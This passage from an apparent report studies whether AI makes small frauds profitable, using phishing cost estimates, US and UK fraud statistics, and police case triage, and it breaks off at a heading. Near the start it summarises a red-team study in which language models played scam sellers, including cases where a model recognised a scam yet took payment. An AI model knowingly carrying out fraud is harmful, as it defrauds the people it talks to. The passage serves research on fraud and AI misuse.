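Only one of these experiments involved a sum typical of diffuse misuse, and it had no human participants. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, studied a common scam in which a seller offers free garden furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten current models each played both the seller and the buyer, with four versions of the buyer that ranged from trusting to wary, for 1,200 conversations in all.

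The buyer paid in 737 conversations, or 61 per cent, usually by the third exchange. Running both sides of every conversation cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. An offender would pay only for the seller's side, which cost less than half a cent per payment with four of the models.

In conversations where the seller went along with the scam, the three more trusting kinds of buyer paid about 90 per cent of the time. The wary buyer, who wanted some proof that the seller was real and could be found, paid 21 per cent of the time. Some sellers invented a name and phone number, so Squire advises people to treat such details in a chat as unverified and not to pay in advance for things they haven't seen in person.

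The models differed a good deal. Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus rarely refused but mostly agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, which is harmless. Five other models showed little or no safety behaviour. In 133 conversations, the seller identified the exchange as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages but took the money anyway. One cautious model protects few people, because an offender can switch to a willing one at the same price.

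Squire acknowledges that the 61 per cent should not be read as a success rate with people. The buyers were instructed to want the furniture and to pay once certain conditions were met, and they were told they were in a simulation. The same model played both buyer and seller, so any gullibility it had as a buyer made it look more skilful as a seller. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which also simulates conversations between models, points out that people have emotions and background knowledge, and can act outside the chat, for example by showing the conversation to a relative who might stop the sale.

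These objections affect the cost estimate much less. If a conversation costs the seller half a cent, a single payment of $35, the smaller deposit the seller may accept, covers the model's bill for 7,000 conversations. Real buyers may take ten times as long to persuade, but one payment in 700 conversations would still be enough. The calculation leaves out everything else the seller needs, including a marketplace account that the platform doesn't close and somewhere to receive the money.

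### The smallest loss that pays

Heiding and colleagues published enough figures to work out how little a victim can lose before a phishing email stops being worth sending:

smallest loss = cost of an attempt ÷ (chance of a click × chance that a click leads to money)

Each automated email cost five cents, four for the AI and one for sending it, and had a 53.8 per cent chance of getting a click. The researchers found no credible figure for the chance that a click leads to money, so they used the median rate at which clicks lead to sales in legitimate marketing, 2.35 per cent. At that rate, the sender breaks even if each victim loses 0.05 ÷ (0.538 × 0.0235), or about $4. With the lowest and highest marketing rates, 0.6 and 7.9 per cent, the break-even loss is about $15.50 and $1.20.

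The study also counts a minute of the offender's time as a cost of each email. At the average Russian wage, which the study uses for offenders abroad, that minute adds nine cents. The table shows the smallest loss to a victim that would make the emails profitable, with and without that minute, and with the lower click rates from the other experiments.

| Who receives the email | Share of emails clicked | Smallest loss, no human time | Smallest loss, one minute of human time |
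|---|---|---|---|
| University volunteers (Heiding and colleagues) | 54% | $4 | $11 |
| Company employees (*Phishing in Organizations*) | 5.67% | $38 | $106 |
| Older volunteers (Heiding and Lermen) | 4.5% | $48 | $134 |

At the volunteers' click rate, a £40 fraud (roughly $50) is easily profitable. At either of the other click rates it is barely profitable, and only if nobody spends even a minute on each email. The true threshold could be higher than any of these figures, because Heiding and colleagues left out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

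The comparison between AI and human fraudsters depends on how the time spent writing each email is counted. The study counts half an hour of expert time for every email, which puts the experts' smallest worthwhile loss at about $216, even at the Russian wage. But in the experiment the same email went to the whole group of 24. Dividing the half hour among them lowers the figure to about $10, slightly below the $11 for an AI email with a minute of human attention. Heiding and colleagues reply that a single email would not work on a large and varied audience, and AI's advantage probably lies with such audiences.

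These calculations also leave out the cost of building the system, which Carlini and colleagues' formula counts as preparation. Heiding and colleagues put it at 260 hours of skilled work, or $16,120. Assuming each successful fraud brings in $136, they found that an offender abroad would need to target about 10,200 people to recover that cost. At $40 per victim, the same method gives about 44,000 targets, of whom about 560 would pay. If enough of those victims came forward, the fraud would far exceed the 50 known victims at which the Police Foundation considers a fraud serious.

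The building cost is a 2024 estimate, and an offender who bought a ready-made tool would avoid most of it. If the tool cost a tenth of that estimate, the fraud would break even at about 56 victims. It would then stay below the Foundation's threshold if seven of them didn't report it.

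## Fraud reports and victim surveys

If AI has made £40 frauds worth committing in practice, some of the victims should appear in the records of the services that take fraud complaints. The FBI and the City of London Police now count the complaints that mention AI. The average loss is about $39,900 in the American complaints and £10,000 in the British ones, so neither group looks much like the victims of £40 frauds.

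High average losses in reports of AI-enabled fraud have several possible explanations. People who lose small amounts may not report the fraud. Victims may notice AI mainly in investment adverts that use a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person's face or voice), and those frauds take large sums. Or AI may not have produced many small frauds.

### How a complaint becomes a statistic

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints from the public through a website. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), analysts give each complaint one crime type, such as extortion or investment fraud, and an adjusted loss. They can then add a descriptor, a label for the tool or medium involved. The "AI Related" descriptor means only that the complaint refers to AI. IC3 counts complaints, so someone who files twice is counted twice, although analysts try to remove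 duplicate losses.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, runs a separate database called the Consumer Sentinel Network. People report to it by phone or online, and nearly 180 other sources contribute, including IC3, so adding the FBI's total to the FTC's would count some frauds twice. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) describes the reports as unverified, and people choose how much detail to give. Loss totals include only reported amounts from $1 to $999,999. None of the FTC's 29 main report categories is for AI.

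Britain's Report Fraud service combines reports from the public with reports from two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) warns that the totals do not reliably measure how much fraud there is or whether it is rising. Many victims never report, the industry bodies cover only their own members, and the counting rules changed when Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud in December 2025.

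ONS prefers the Crime Survey for England and Wales for measuring trends. Interviewers visit a sample of people aged 16 and over at home and ask about crimes they experienced in the past year, whether or not they told anyone. ONS scales the answers up to the whole population. Changes to police forms don't affect the result. The survey can also pick up people who never called what happened to them fraud, because it includes cases where a customer paid for goods that never arrived.

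The survey leaves out businesses, tourists and people who live in care homes, student halls or prisons. It therefore does not count cases where a retailer refunds a customer who sent an AI-generated photograph of a cracked plate.

### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025 IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints with losses of $20.877 billion, an average of about $20,700 per complaint, including those from people who lost nothing. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2 per cent) carried the AI label, with losses of $893 million (4.3 per cent of total losses).

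Investment fraud explains most of the gap between the average loss of $39,900 for AI complaints and $20,700 for all complaints. It accounts for $632 million of the AI losses and nearly a fifth of the AI complaints, compared with 7 per cent of all complaints. If investment fraud had made up the same share of AI complaints as of all complaints, the AI average would have been about $24,000. Outside investment fraud, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

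Dividing the FBI's loss totals by its complaint counts gives the figures for some of the main crime types:

| Type of complaint | Share that mention AI | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 6.0% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Confidence and romance | 2.7% | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| Extortion | 2.0% | $1,400 | $1,700 |
| Non-payment and non-delivery | 1.1% | $8,900 | $6,100 |
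| Phishing and spoofing | 0.4% | $1,100 | $12,800 |
| All complaints | 2.2% | $20,700 | $39,900 |

Fake shops fall under non-delivery and dating profiles under romance, and in both categories the AI complaints involve smaller losses than average. There are only 609 and 626 of these complaints, so a few very large losses could reverse either comparison. People who report phishing mention AI less often than those in any other category in the table, although AI writes such emails very cheaply. Most of them presumably don't know whether a person or AI wrote the email.

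The FBI's breakdown of AI complaints by crime type omits about 8,900 of them, or two in five, although FBI rules allow the AI label only on complaints that already have a crime type. The missing complaints account for about $95 million in losses, an average of $10,700 each. The "No Lead Value" category in an FBI table for one state cannot fully explain the gap, because complaints in that category have no recorded losses.

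Reported losses differ greatly by the victim's age. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI complaints and lost about $112,000 each on average, while complainants aged 17 or younger filed 355 and lost about $360 each. The FBI also labelled 214 AI complaints as crimes against children, a category that concerns sexual abuse and exploitation. Losses in those complaints totalled less than $10,000, so dollar figures barely reflect some of the worst harm in the data.

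In Britain, the City of London Police (2026) counted 193 reports in 2024-25 in which the victim identified AI as a factor, and 956 in 2025-26. Total losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, and the average loss per report from about £6,200 to £10,000. Investment fraud was the largest category in both years. The 2025-26 average is still well below the usual loss from investment fraud. According to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026), 34,673 people reported losing £879.8 million that year, or about £25,400 each. The average for AI-related reports is closer to the £9,500 average for romance fraud in FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year* (2026).

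The fivefold rise in British reports is hard to interpret because the new reporting service opened two thirds of the way through the second year. ONS attributes part of the general rise in fraud reports to improvements in the reporting system, and a better form might also prompt more people to mention AI.

The share of reports linked to AI also differs widely between the two countries. The 956 British reports are roughly 3 in every 1,000 that the public made directly to Report Fraud over a similar period, while in the United States 22 in every 1,000 complaints carry the AI label. It seems unlikely that American offenders use AI seven or eight times as often as British ones. The gap more likely reflects differences in the questions on the forms, how staff code the answers and how much victims have heard about AI.

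### What an average loss hides

The FBI and the City of London Police have published totals for AI complaints, but no medians or loss bands, so their figures don't show how losses were distributed. An average loss of £10,000 across 956 reports could mean that nearly everyone lost about £10,000, or that 900 people lost £100 and the other 56 lost about £170,000 each.

Across fraud as a whole, the mean loss can be far larger than the typical one. The FTC received 2.6 million fraud reports in 2024, of which 987,520 mentioned a loss. The mean loss was about $12,700, and the median was $497. About a quarter of those who lost money lost $100 or less, and 63 per cent lost $1,000 or less. Even if everyone in that 63 per cent had lost the maximum for their reporting band, their losses would total only $195 million, less than 2 per cent of the $12.5 billion total.

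The median also varies with the type of fraud: it was $130 for online shopping and $9,196 for investments. The FBI's average for non-delivery, $8,900, is nearly 70 times the FTC's median for online shopping. The categories don't match exactly, but a few very large losses probably account for much of the difference.

The Crime Survey has the best figures on small losses, since it doesn't rely on people coming forward. Its latest breakdown by size is from the year to March 2025, when ONS estimated 4.2 million incidents of fraud. About 3 million involved a loss, and among those:

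- 70 per cent cost the victim less than £250
- 19 per cent cost between £250 and £999
- 11 per cent cost £1,000 or more, including 1 per cent that cost £10,000 or more.

Nearly four in five incidents involved no loss or a loss under £250. The average loss in British fraud reports that mention AI is as large as the losses of the 1 per cent of surveyed victims who lost the most.

Victims often recover small losses. They got all their money back in 70 per cent of incidents with a loss, mostly because the rate was 85 per cent for bank and credit account fraud. For consumer and retail fraud, it was 48 per cent.

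The average loss in bank records is also small. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts losses in 2025 at almost £2,500 a minute across about eight victims, or a little over £300 each. UK Finance counts defrauded cards and accounts, so one person can appear several times. Even so, this average is about a thirtieth of that in reports that mention AI.

### People who never report

Complaint databases probably underrepresent small frauds, because there is good reason to think that people who lose little are less likely to report. The FTC's congressional testimony *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) cites research by Anderson, who found that only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a type of American consumer organisation. At that rate, a fake shop with 20,000 victims would produce 960 complaints, spread over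 several agencies. The FTC has estimated that, after allowing for under-reporting, fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the losses they reported.

In the year to June 2026, the survey estimated 4.5 million incidents of fraud in England and Wales, and the public reported 348,944 offences directly to Report Fraud, or roughly 8 for every 100 incidents. The share of individual victims who report is probably lower, because some of those reports come from businesses. Many people with a fraudulent card payment will have told their bank and seen no reason to tell anyone else.

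Comparing the FTC's loss bands with the survey's gives an idea of how much the size of a loss affects whether people report it. About 43 per cent of the losses reported to the FTC in 2024 were $300 or less (roughly £235 at the time). In the British survey, 70 per cent of losses were under £250. If losses in the two countries have the same distribution, small losses make up 70 per cent of all losses but 43 per cent of reports, while larger ones make up 30 per cent of losses and 57 per cent of reports. A person with a small loss would then be about a third as likely to report it as a person with a larger one.

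This estimate is crude, because many small losses in the British survey are card frauds that a bank refunded, and Americans may lose larger sums. But if it is even roughly right, a database of complaints will greatly underrepresent £40 frauds, whether or not they involve AI.

### Whether victims can tell

The count of AI complaints also depends on whether victims notice that AI was used. The City of London Police describes a victim who invested after seeing a video of a celebrity on social media, and only later found warnings that the video was probably AI-generated. A celebrity deepfake reaches thousands of people, so journalists or the celebrity may expose it. Nobody is likely to publish a warning about an AI-written chat on boot sizes, so the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

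In Gressel and colleagues' WhatsApp experiment, nearly all the participants took the AI agent for a human. If the agent had been a real swindler, almost none of their complaints would have mentioned AI. Fraud victims usually have to guess whether AI was involved, whereas email filters can examine the text of a message for signs of a language model.

In the FBI's figures, AI-related complaints account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses. The FBI argues from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't support the conclusion, because the figures would look the same if most investment fraudsters had never used AI.

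Some complaints with the AI label probably did not involve AI, so the $893 million may not be "a floor, not a ceiling", as a report in SecureWorld (2026), a security news site, calls it. The FTC has taken action against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could earn for customers. A complaint from someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" service would meet the FBI's definition even if the fraudster used no AI. Victims can also blame AI for things they did not witness. For example, some told the City of London Police that criminals had cloned their voices to get past telephone banking security, in calls the victims were not on.

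Some simple algebra shows how little the count reveals. Let a be the share of frauds that really involve AI, s the chance that a victim of such a fraud mentions AI, and e the chance that any other victim mentions it by mistake. The share of complaints that mention AI is then

m = a × s + (1 − a) × e

For IC3, m is 2.2 per cent. It would have that value if half of all frauds involved AI, 4.4 per cent of their victims noticed and nobody mentioned AI by mistake. It would have about the same value if only 1 per cent of frauds involved AI, every victim of those frauds noticed and 1.2 per cent of other victims wrongly suspected AI.

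The average reported loss is just as ambiguous. In an invented example, 1,000 frauds all use AI, and 900 of them cost £40 each while 100 cost £10,000 each. If 2 per cent of the small victims report and 5 per cent of those mention AI, while 20 per cent of the large victims report and half of those mention it, the police would on average receive about one AI report from a small victim and ten from large victims. The average loss in those reports would be about £9,200. An average close to the British one can therefore come from a set of frauds in which nine out of ten are tiny.

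This makes the high averages poor evidence against a shift to small frauds, but it is not evidence for one either. Trends in overall fraud are more useful for detecting such a shift, because they do not depend on anyone recognising AI.

### Whether the small frauds are growing

American consumers reported to the FTC that they lost $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, nearly 430 per cent more than in 2020. The FTC attributes the growth largely to a sharp rise in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. If harm is measured in dollars, this is strong evidence against a shift to small crimes, at least among people who report fraud.

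The evidence from victim numbers is less clear. The FTC (2025) reported that the number of fraud reports hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, but the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent. About 990,000 people therefore reported losing money, up from roughly 710,000. Total losses rose by only 25 per cent, so the average loss per person who lost money fell by about a tenth, from roughly $14,000 to $12,700. An influx of smaller losses would lower the average, and so might a change in which organisations send reports to the database, since these vary from year to year.

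Total reported losses to imposter scams, in which the fraudster pretends to be a bank, an official or a relative, rose from $2.95 billion in 2024 to $3.5 billion in 2025, while the median loss fell from $800 to $700. The $700 figure comes from Quartz (2026), which also notes that roughly four in five people who reported an imposter scam had lost nothing.

*Top Ten Scams of 2025* (2026), the annual list from the complaints site Fraud.org, found the opposite for another kind of fraud. The median loss from phishing and spoofing more than doubled in a year, from $1,000 to $2,060. The list covers far fewer complaints, only 1,376 of all kinds, so the median for a single type of scam could easily change a lot from year to year by chance.

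UK Finance counted more than 4 million fraud cases in Britain in 2025, up 31 per cent since 2023. Tennant (2026), who reports the figure in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, attributes the rise largely to AI. Britain's National Assessment Centre also judges that criminals are using generative AI more. Its assessment draws on intelligence and published sources, which are good evidence that offenders have adopted the tools but can't show how many extra frauds resulted.

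The Crime Survey is a better test of the theory that the need to talk to victims limited small frauds, because it counts bank and card fraud separately. It estimated 4.5 million fraud incidents in the year to June 2026, 11 per cent more than a year earlier, but ONS attributes the increase to bank and credit account fraud, which rose 13 per cent to 2.8 million. These frauds usually involve stolen card or account details, and in the year to March 2025 victims had no contact with the offender in 90 per cent of them.

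All other fraud, which includes fake shops, romance scams and investment scams, came to about 1.7 million incidents in both the year to March 2025 and the year to June 2026. Chatbots improved a great deal in between, so the nearly unchanged total counts somewhat against the conversation theory.

The theory looks better over a longer period. Those other frauds had risen 88 per cent since the year to March 2017, from 910,000, and consumer and retail fraud alone rose 23 per cent in the year to March 2025. Interviewers for that year's survey asked about crimes committed between April 2023 and February 2025, when fraudsters first had good chatbots. But victims had no contact with the offender in 68 per cent of consumer and retail frauds, and online shopping grew over the same years for reasons unrelated to AI. Fraudsters could still have used AI to write fake shops' pages.

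Small frauds are very common and probably more common than a few years ago, but the data do not show that AI caused the rise. Large losses have grown too, and they account for nearly all the money lost. The survey's flat total for frauds other than bank and card fraud is the best available evidence that there had been no large increase in AI-run chat frauds by the middle of 2026. However, that total is a rounded estimate from a sample and would not reveal a change of 50,000 incidents.

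### What a survey would need to ask

The Crime Survey reaches people who never report fraud, so it is the obvious place to measure small frauds that use AI. ONS's published fraud results include no figure for AI use. Just adding the question "Did the offender use AI?" would produce a number with the same defects as the FBI's.

Interviewers would do better to begin with things the victim could observe, such as whether they exchanged messages with the offender, for how many days, how quickly the replies came, and whether they came at all hours. They could also ask whether the victim saw a video of a famous person or heard the voice of someone they knew. They could then ask whether the victim thinks AI was involved and why, because a victim whose bank confirmed that a video was fake gives much better evidence than one who found the replies a bit stiff. Interviewers should separately record whether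 the offender was selling something described as AI.

The survey's questions about money should use narrower bands. The lowest band in ONS's published results runs up to £250 and includes 70 per cent of losses. The break-even losses in the phishing experiments ran from about $4 to $134, so a fraud that only became profitable because of AI would most likely be hidden in that band. Divisions at £10, £50 and £100 would show whether very small losses are growing. The survey should also record the loss before any refund, since a refund doesn't show what the fraudster earned.

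It should also ask whom the victim told. Researchers could then break the answers down by size of loss, measure how much less often people report small frauds, and correct the police figures accordingly, instead of guessing from two countries' tables as above.

Researchers could then estimate how often victims are wrong about AI. They would show volunteers a set of real scam conversations, some run by people and some by chatbots, and ask the same question as the survey. This gives values for s and e, and the earlier formula can be turned round to find the true share of frauds that involve AI:

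a = (m − e) ÷ (s − e)

If 5 per cent of victims in the survey mention AI, and volunteers recognise it in 20 per cent of the conversations where it is present and wrongly suspect it in 2 per cent of the rest, then the true share is about 17 per cent. The method becomes unreliable if people can hardly tell the difference. With recognition at 3 per cent and false suspicion at 2 per cent, a rise in the survey result from 2.5 to 2.9 per cent would raise the estimated share of frauds involving AI from 50 to 90 per cent. The WhatsApp experiment suggests that people may do almost this badly with long chats. For those, interviewers would have to ask for evidence, such as a website address, a phone number or a screenshot, which specialists could compare with scams already known to use AI.

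Sample size is also a problem. ONS's estimates imply about 9 incidents of fraud for every 100 people aged 16 and over. A survey of 30,000 people would find about 2,750 incidents, of which about 580 would have involved any contact with the offender, based on the share in the year to March 2025. If one in twenty of those victims mentioned AI, the researchers would have 29 cases, too few to divide into loss bands. They would have to combine several years of interviews or put a short set of fraud questions to a much larger sample.

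## Police records: which reports are investigated

Most people who lose £40 to a fraudster never tell the police, and few of those who do will hear from a detective. In the year to March 2025, Action Fraud, then the national reporting service, recorded 299,046 frauds. That year, police in England and Wales closed 5,530 fraud offences with a charge or summons. Both figures come from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025), the latest official bulletin to cover fraud cases.

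### From report to charge

A report goes first to the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, where software scores it and searches for links to other reports. Crime reviewers read the reports that score high enough and look for a viable lead. The Bureau sends the promising cases to a local force, typically the one covering the area where the suspect lives. A case may contain a single offence or hundreds that seem to be the work of the same people. The force decides whether to investigate, and an investigation may not end in a charge.

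| Stage | Frauds, year to March 2025 | Share that got this far |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds against individuals (Crime Survey estimate) | 4.2 million | |
| Frauds Action Fraud recorded | 299,046 | 7% of the survey estimate |
| Offences the Bureau sent to a force | 50,715 | at most 17% of Action Fraud's total |
| Offences a force chose to investigate | no figure | |
| Offences that ended in a charge or summons | 5,530 | 11% of the number sent |

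The 17 per cent is a maximum because some of the offences sent to forces came from the industry bodies Cifas and UK Finance. With their reports included, the Bureau sent forces 4 per cent of all recorded frauds.

The 11 per cent is an even rougher figure, because the Home Office cannot match a fraud to its outcome, and a charge in 2025 may belong to a report from several years before. More than half of the offences referred to police forces, 27,832, went to London's Metropolitan Police, largely because of one very large case. The national total doubled that year, but the total for all other forces rose by only 14 per cent. The same 5,530 charges would be 22 per cent of the previous year's 24,870 referrals.

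Of the 42,847 fraud offences that forces closed in the year, 29 per cent had no identified suspect. In another 30 per cent, the police had a suspect and a victim willing to support the case, but not enough evidence.

Fraud leads to charges less often than other crime, but few other crimes lead to charges either. Police brought charges in 6.3 per cent of violent, sexual, property and other offences with a victim that year, compared with fewer than 2 charges for every 100 frauds that Action Fraud recorded. They closed 71 per cent of thefts without identifying a suspect.

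These figures allow a rough estimate of p in Becker's model, the chance that an offence ends in a conviction. About 82 per cent of fraud prosecutions succeed, according to the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026), so 5,530 charges would lead to about 4,500 convictions. With 4.2 million frauds, the chance of conviction is roughly 1 in 900, and lower if frauds against businesses are included. An offender who dreads conviction as much as losing £10,000 would face an expected punishment of about £11 per fraud, much less than the £40 gain. The chance of conviction for a £40 fraud is presumably much smaller than this average.

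### What the score rewards

The City of London Police, which runs the Bureau, described its scoring to the consumer organisation Which? some years ago. In Which?'s *Scam victims ignored by police fraud reporting system*, Chief Inspector Paul Carroll, then the Bureau's head of fraud, said a case scores partly on how fast it grows, since two linked reports might become a large network within a day. The score also reflects the victim's vulnerability, including whether they have been a victim before and how badly the loss affects their finances. The software searches for words connected with suicide, mental health or terrorism and immediately forwards reports that contain them.

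The boot-shop operator from the invented case would score low. If 2 per cent of the 3,000 victims reported, the Bureau would receive 60 reports over six months, spread over thirty shops and a few dozen dating profiles. The number of reports about any one shop would not grow. A £40 loss would rarely damage a victim's finances, and few boot buyers would mention suicide in their reports.

The police would have the best chance of linking the reports through details that appear in more than one of them. *How do forces, Action Fraud, and the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau work together?*, a Justice Inspectorates report from the Action Fraud years, lists the "solvability factors" that the Bureau's system picked out: a bank account, a postal address, an internet address or a telephone number. The man who sent a train fare by bank transfer can report an account number, but the woman who paid for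 boots by card may have only the address of a website that no longer exists. The police are therefore more likely to connect the victims of the dating profiles than those of the shops, even if all the money reached the same person.

Some reports never reached a human reader. The City of London Police told Which? that this happened in a minority of cases, where the victim gave no useful details of the suspect, the bank account or the circumstances. The Bureau could also check only about half of the roughly 19,000 crimes with promising leads that came in every month, according to a 2019 review cited in Which?'s *Why are fraudsters getting away with it?*

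The effective threshold therefore depended on workload. During an inspection in 2018, the Bureau was up to three months behind and had raised the score a case needed to be reviewed. If chatbots increased the number of small frauds, and victims reported them at the same rate, the Bureau would have to raise the score again unless it added staff. The new cases would then displace some that reviewers would have read before.

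The scoring can also miss cases that a local officer would find easy. Which? describes a victim who lost thousands of pounds from a bank account during periods away from home. Some of the money was spent in local shops, which might have had camera footage. A police inspector was told the case had not met the threshold, but officers arrested a suspect after the victim went to the local force. Each month, the inspector's team received basic details of 600 to 650 reports from local victims, but only about ten full cases to investigate.

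Since then the Bureau has given more weight to how solvable a case is. The City of London Police's *National Delivery Plan Performance Report* for July to September 2025 links this change to a rise in "positive outcomes", such as charges and cautions. Forces recorded 2,499 of these in the quarter, 37 per cent more than a year earlier, and closed 9,695 cases with no further action. The Home Office likewise credits better case selection for a 23 per cent fall in cases closed without a suspect.

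Assigning detectives to solvable cases is sensible, but it affects who ends up in court. A fraudster who lives in Leicester and uses their own bank account is much more likely to be taken to court than one who runs a chatbot from another country, so court records are a poor guide to how many people use chatbots to commit fraud from abroad.

### Was there a £100,000 line?

The size of a loss affects the decision to investigate, but accounts differ on whether a fixed minimum ever applied. Commander Adams of the City of London Police told Which? that the force weighs the chance of success against the work involved, the loss and its limited resources. The Times reported that the "computer says no" to investigating losses below £100,000. Carroll denied this to Which?, saying that nothing automatically separates out losses above that sum and that some smaller cases do go forward.

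Recent figures support Carroll, at least for single victims. The Home Office's strategy estimates that about 75,000 frauds cost an individual £10,000 or more in the year to March 2024, and the survey breakdown in the last section implies about 30,000 the year after. Losses of £100,000 or more must be far rarer, and many of those victims don't report. Yet the Bureau sent forces 24,870 offences in the first of those years and 50,715 in the second. Unless most were frauds against businesses, the great majority must have involved less than £100,000 each. Linked offences may still have exceeded that sum in total, and these figures don't show how the software worked when The Times wrote about it.

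However, scoring cases can have much the same effect as setting a cutoff. When reviewers can read only half of the viable cases, those with small losses and no known links are likely to go unread, regardless of the rules about £100,000.

A large loss did not guarantee an investigation either. Sky News (2026) describes the case of Carolyn Woods, who lost £850,000 to a romance fraudster and was told in 2013 to fill in Action Fraud's online form. Police acted after Sky News traced the man to Spain and Switzerland, and it took four more years to bring him to justice.

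The Fraud Advisory Panel (2017) called for national criteria for accepting cases and wanted every force to be required to publish them and report on its performance. It argued that more victims would report fraud if they could predict what would happen to their cases. An operator could also read the criteria and keep each fraud just below the threshold, but this hardly matters for a £40 fraud, which is already far below any likely threshold.

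### The local force's decision

After the Bureau passes on a case, a police force still has to decide whether to investigate it. The evidence on this step is mostly historical. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) visited 11 forces in 2018 for *Fraud: Time to Choose* (2019). One force had closed 96 per cent of the cases it received from the Bureau without further action, including some with named suspects. The staff responsible told inspectors their job was to "reduce demand". Other forces gave every case to an investigator.

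Two of the 11 forces together received 46 per cent of all cases the Bureau sent out in 2017 and closed 37 per cent of those without investigation. Only two of the 11 forces made fraud an explicit priority. One officer explained the general lack of interest by saying that fraud "does not bang, bleed, or shout". One force's triage policy still followed a 2004 Home Office circular that the department had withdrawn.

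The inspectors' 96 per cent figure concerned one force that was declining cases with evidence in them. People sometimes confuse it with a figure from the year before, when Which? (2018) reported in a headline that more than 96 per cent of reported fraud cases went unsolved. That figure measured case outcomes across the 30 local forces that answered Which?'s freedom-of-information requests, and Which? warned that the data was messy.

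When the inspectors returned, forces were recording cases more consistently and making better use of the Bureau's intelligence, but HMICFRS's *A review of 'Fraud: Time to choose'* concluded that resources still did not match the work.

No recent national figure shows how many cases forces turn down. The closest is the number of offences with no recorded outcome. At the end of September 2025, this was 33,649 of the offences the Bureau had sent to forces over the six years to March 2025, excluding the Metropolitan Police's huge case. A single force held a large proportion of them, and the City of London Police was still trying to engage it. Some will still be under investigation, and for others the force may not have returned the paperwork.

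### Report Fraud since December 2025

Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud, has a new website, a new call centre and a data system that the government expects to give local forces better intelligence sooner. The City of London Police reports that the average time to review a report, decide whether to send it to a force and update the victim fell from 37 days in January 2026 to five in June. Many reports now take a day or two. The January figure came soon after the changeover, so part of the improvement may be recovery from a difficult start, but five days is still much shorter than the three-month delays of 2018.

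Speed matters for small frauds because a fake shop may be gone in a month. A reviewer who reads the report within a week has some chance of finding the website and bank account still in use.

More than 180,000 victims also received an outcome to their reports in those six months. An outcome can be a letter that explains why the police have closed the case and gives advice on avoiding another fraud. In the year to March 2025, the Bureau sent forces about 25,000 offences every six months on average, a figure inflated by one very large case. Even at that rate, it would have sent them only one offence for every seven victims who received an outcome, so most of the outcomes must have been notices that nobody would investigate. Telling victims this promptly is kinder than leaving them waiting for months, but it does not make the operator any more likely to be caught.

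It is unknown whether a larger share of reports now leads to an investigation. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) came out in July without its usual fraud chapter, because the Home Office had let the City of London Police suspend the data while it moved to the new system. Before the launch, while staff were busy testing the software, the Bureau sent out 57 per cent fewer cases between July and September 2025 than a year earlier, again excluding the Metropolitan Police's large case. The City of London Police expected the numbers to recover once staff were trained.

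The missing chapter would not have settled the question about small frauds, because the Home Office breaks down fraud outcomes by force and type of outcome, but not by size of loss or whether the victim mentioned AI. Publishing the number of reports, referrals and charges for a few ranges of loss would show directly where the threshold falls.

### The United States and Ireland

American victims have no single body that receives their reports and assigns the cases. In *Fraud and Scams* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a think tank, Jillian Snider describes how local police often take the details, refer the victim to the FBI's complaint centre or the FTC, and file the matter as an isolated local case. A witness told Congress in 2026 that such cases often fail to reach the federal investigators who could connect them. About 20 per cent of victims tell the local police and 13 or 14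 per cent tell a federal agency, so many reports go to the organisation least able to link them.

A case can fail this way even without a written minimum. A detective with no suspect nearby and no means of tracing the money has nothing to work on, however large the loss. Snider describes a 71-year-old California widower who lost a $1 million retirement account to a scammer called "Tina". The FBI, the FTC and the Secret Service could not help him. Britain's central Bureau screens out most reports, but it can compare those from different places, such as one from a boot buyer in Devon and another from a boot buyer in Durham.

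The Irish Times' *Garda may seek legislative change to address backlog* (2026) reported that Irish police had a backlog of more than 60,000 fraud offences, in a country of about five and a half million people, although a continuing operation had led to 782 arrests. A backlog can also act as a threshold. If officers take urgent or serious cases first, a small fraud may wait until the phone records are no longer available. In New Zealand, police score files and close the weakest, which at least lets victims know that their case won't be pursued.

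### Why police leave small frauds alone

Britain has around 1,000 specialist fraud officers, according to a parliamentary committee's figure that Which? quoted in 2023. The public makes about 300,000 reports a year, so to investigate them all, each officer would have to take on 300, more than one every working day. Fraud cases take an average of 626 days to reach a charge, compared with 80 for the average case. A force that investigated every £40 loss would have to drop other cases, which would usually be worse for the victims.

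Many offenders are also beyond the reach of British police. The Home Office estimates that over two-thirds of fraud cases have an international element, which can range from a foreign bank account to a gang operating entirely from abroad. A detective may spend weeks on a small case before finding that it leads to a country whose authorities won't cooperate.

The strongest argument for thresholds is that prosecution may not be the best response. If a hundred detective hours could either convict one person who sold non-existent boots or help a bank close fifty accounts used to receive stolen money, closing the accounts may well be the better use of time. The Home Office takes this view of high-volume fraud in its strategy. It prefers quick civil action where the evidence is too weak to prosecute, and it has put £31 million into an Online Crime Centre, where police, intelligence agencies, banks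 and technology companies are to share data, block calls, freeze accounts and take down websites.

The shortage of detectives is a much weaker excuse once somebody has linked thousands of small losses to one person.

### Ways to reach them

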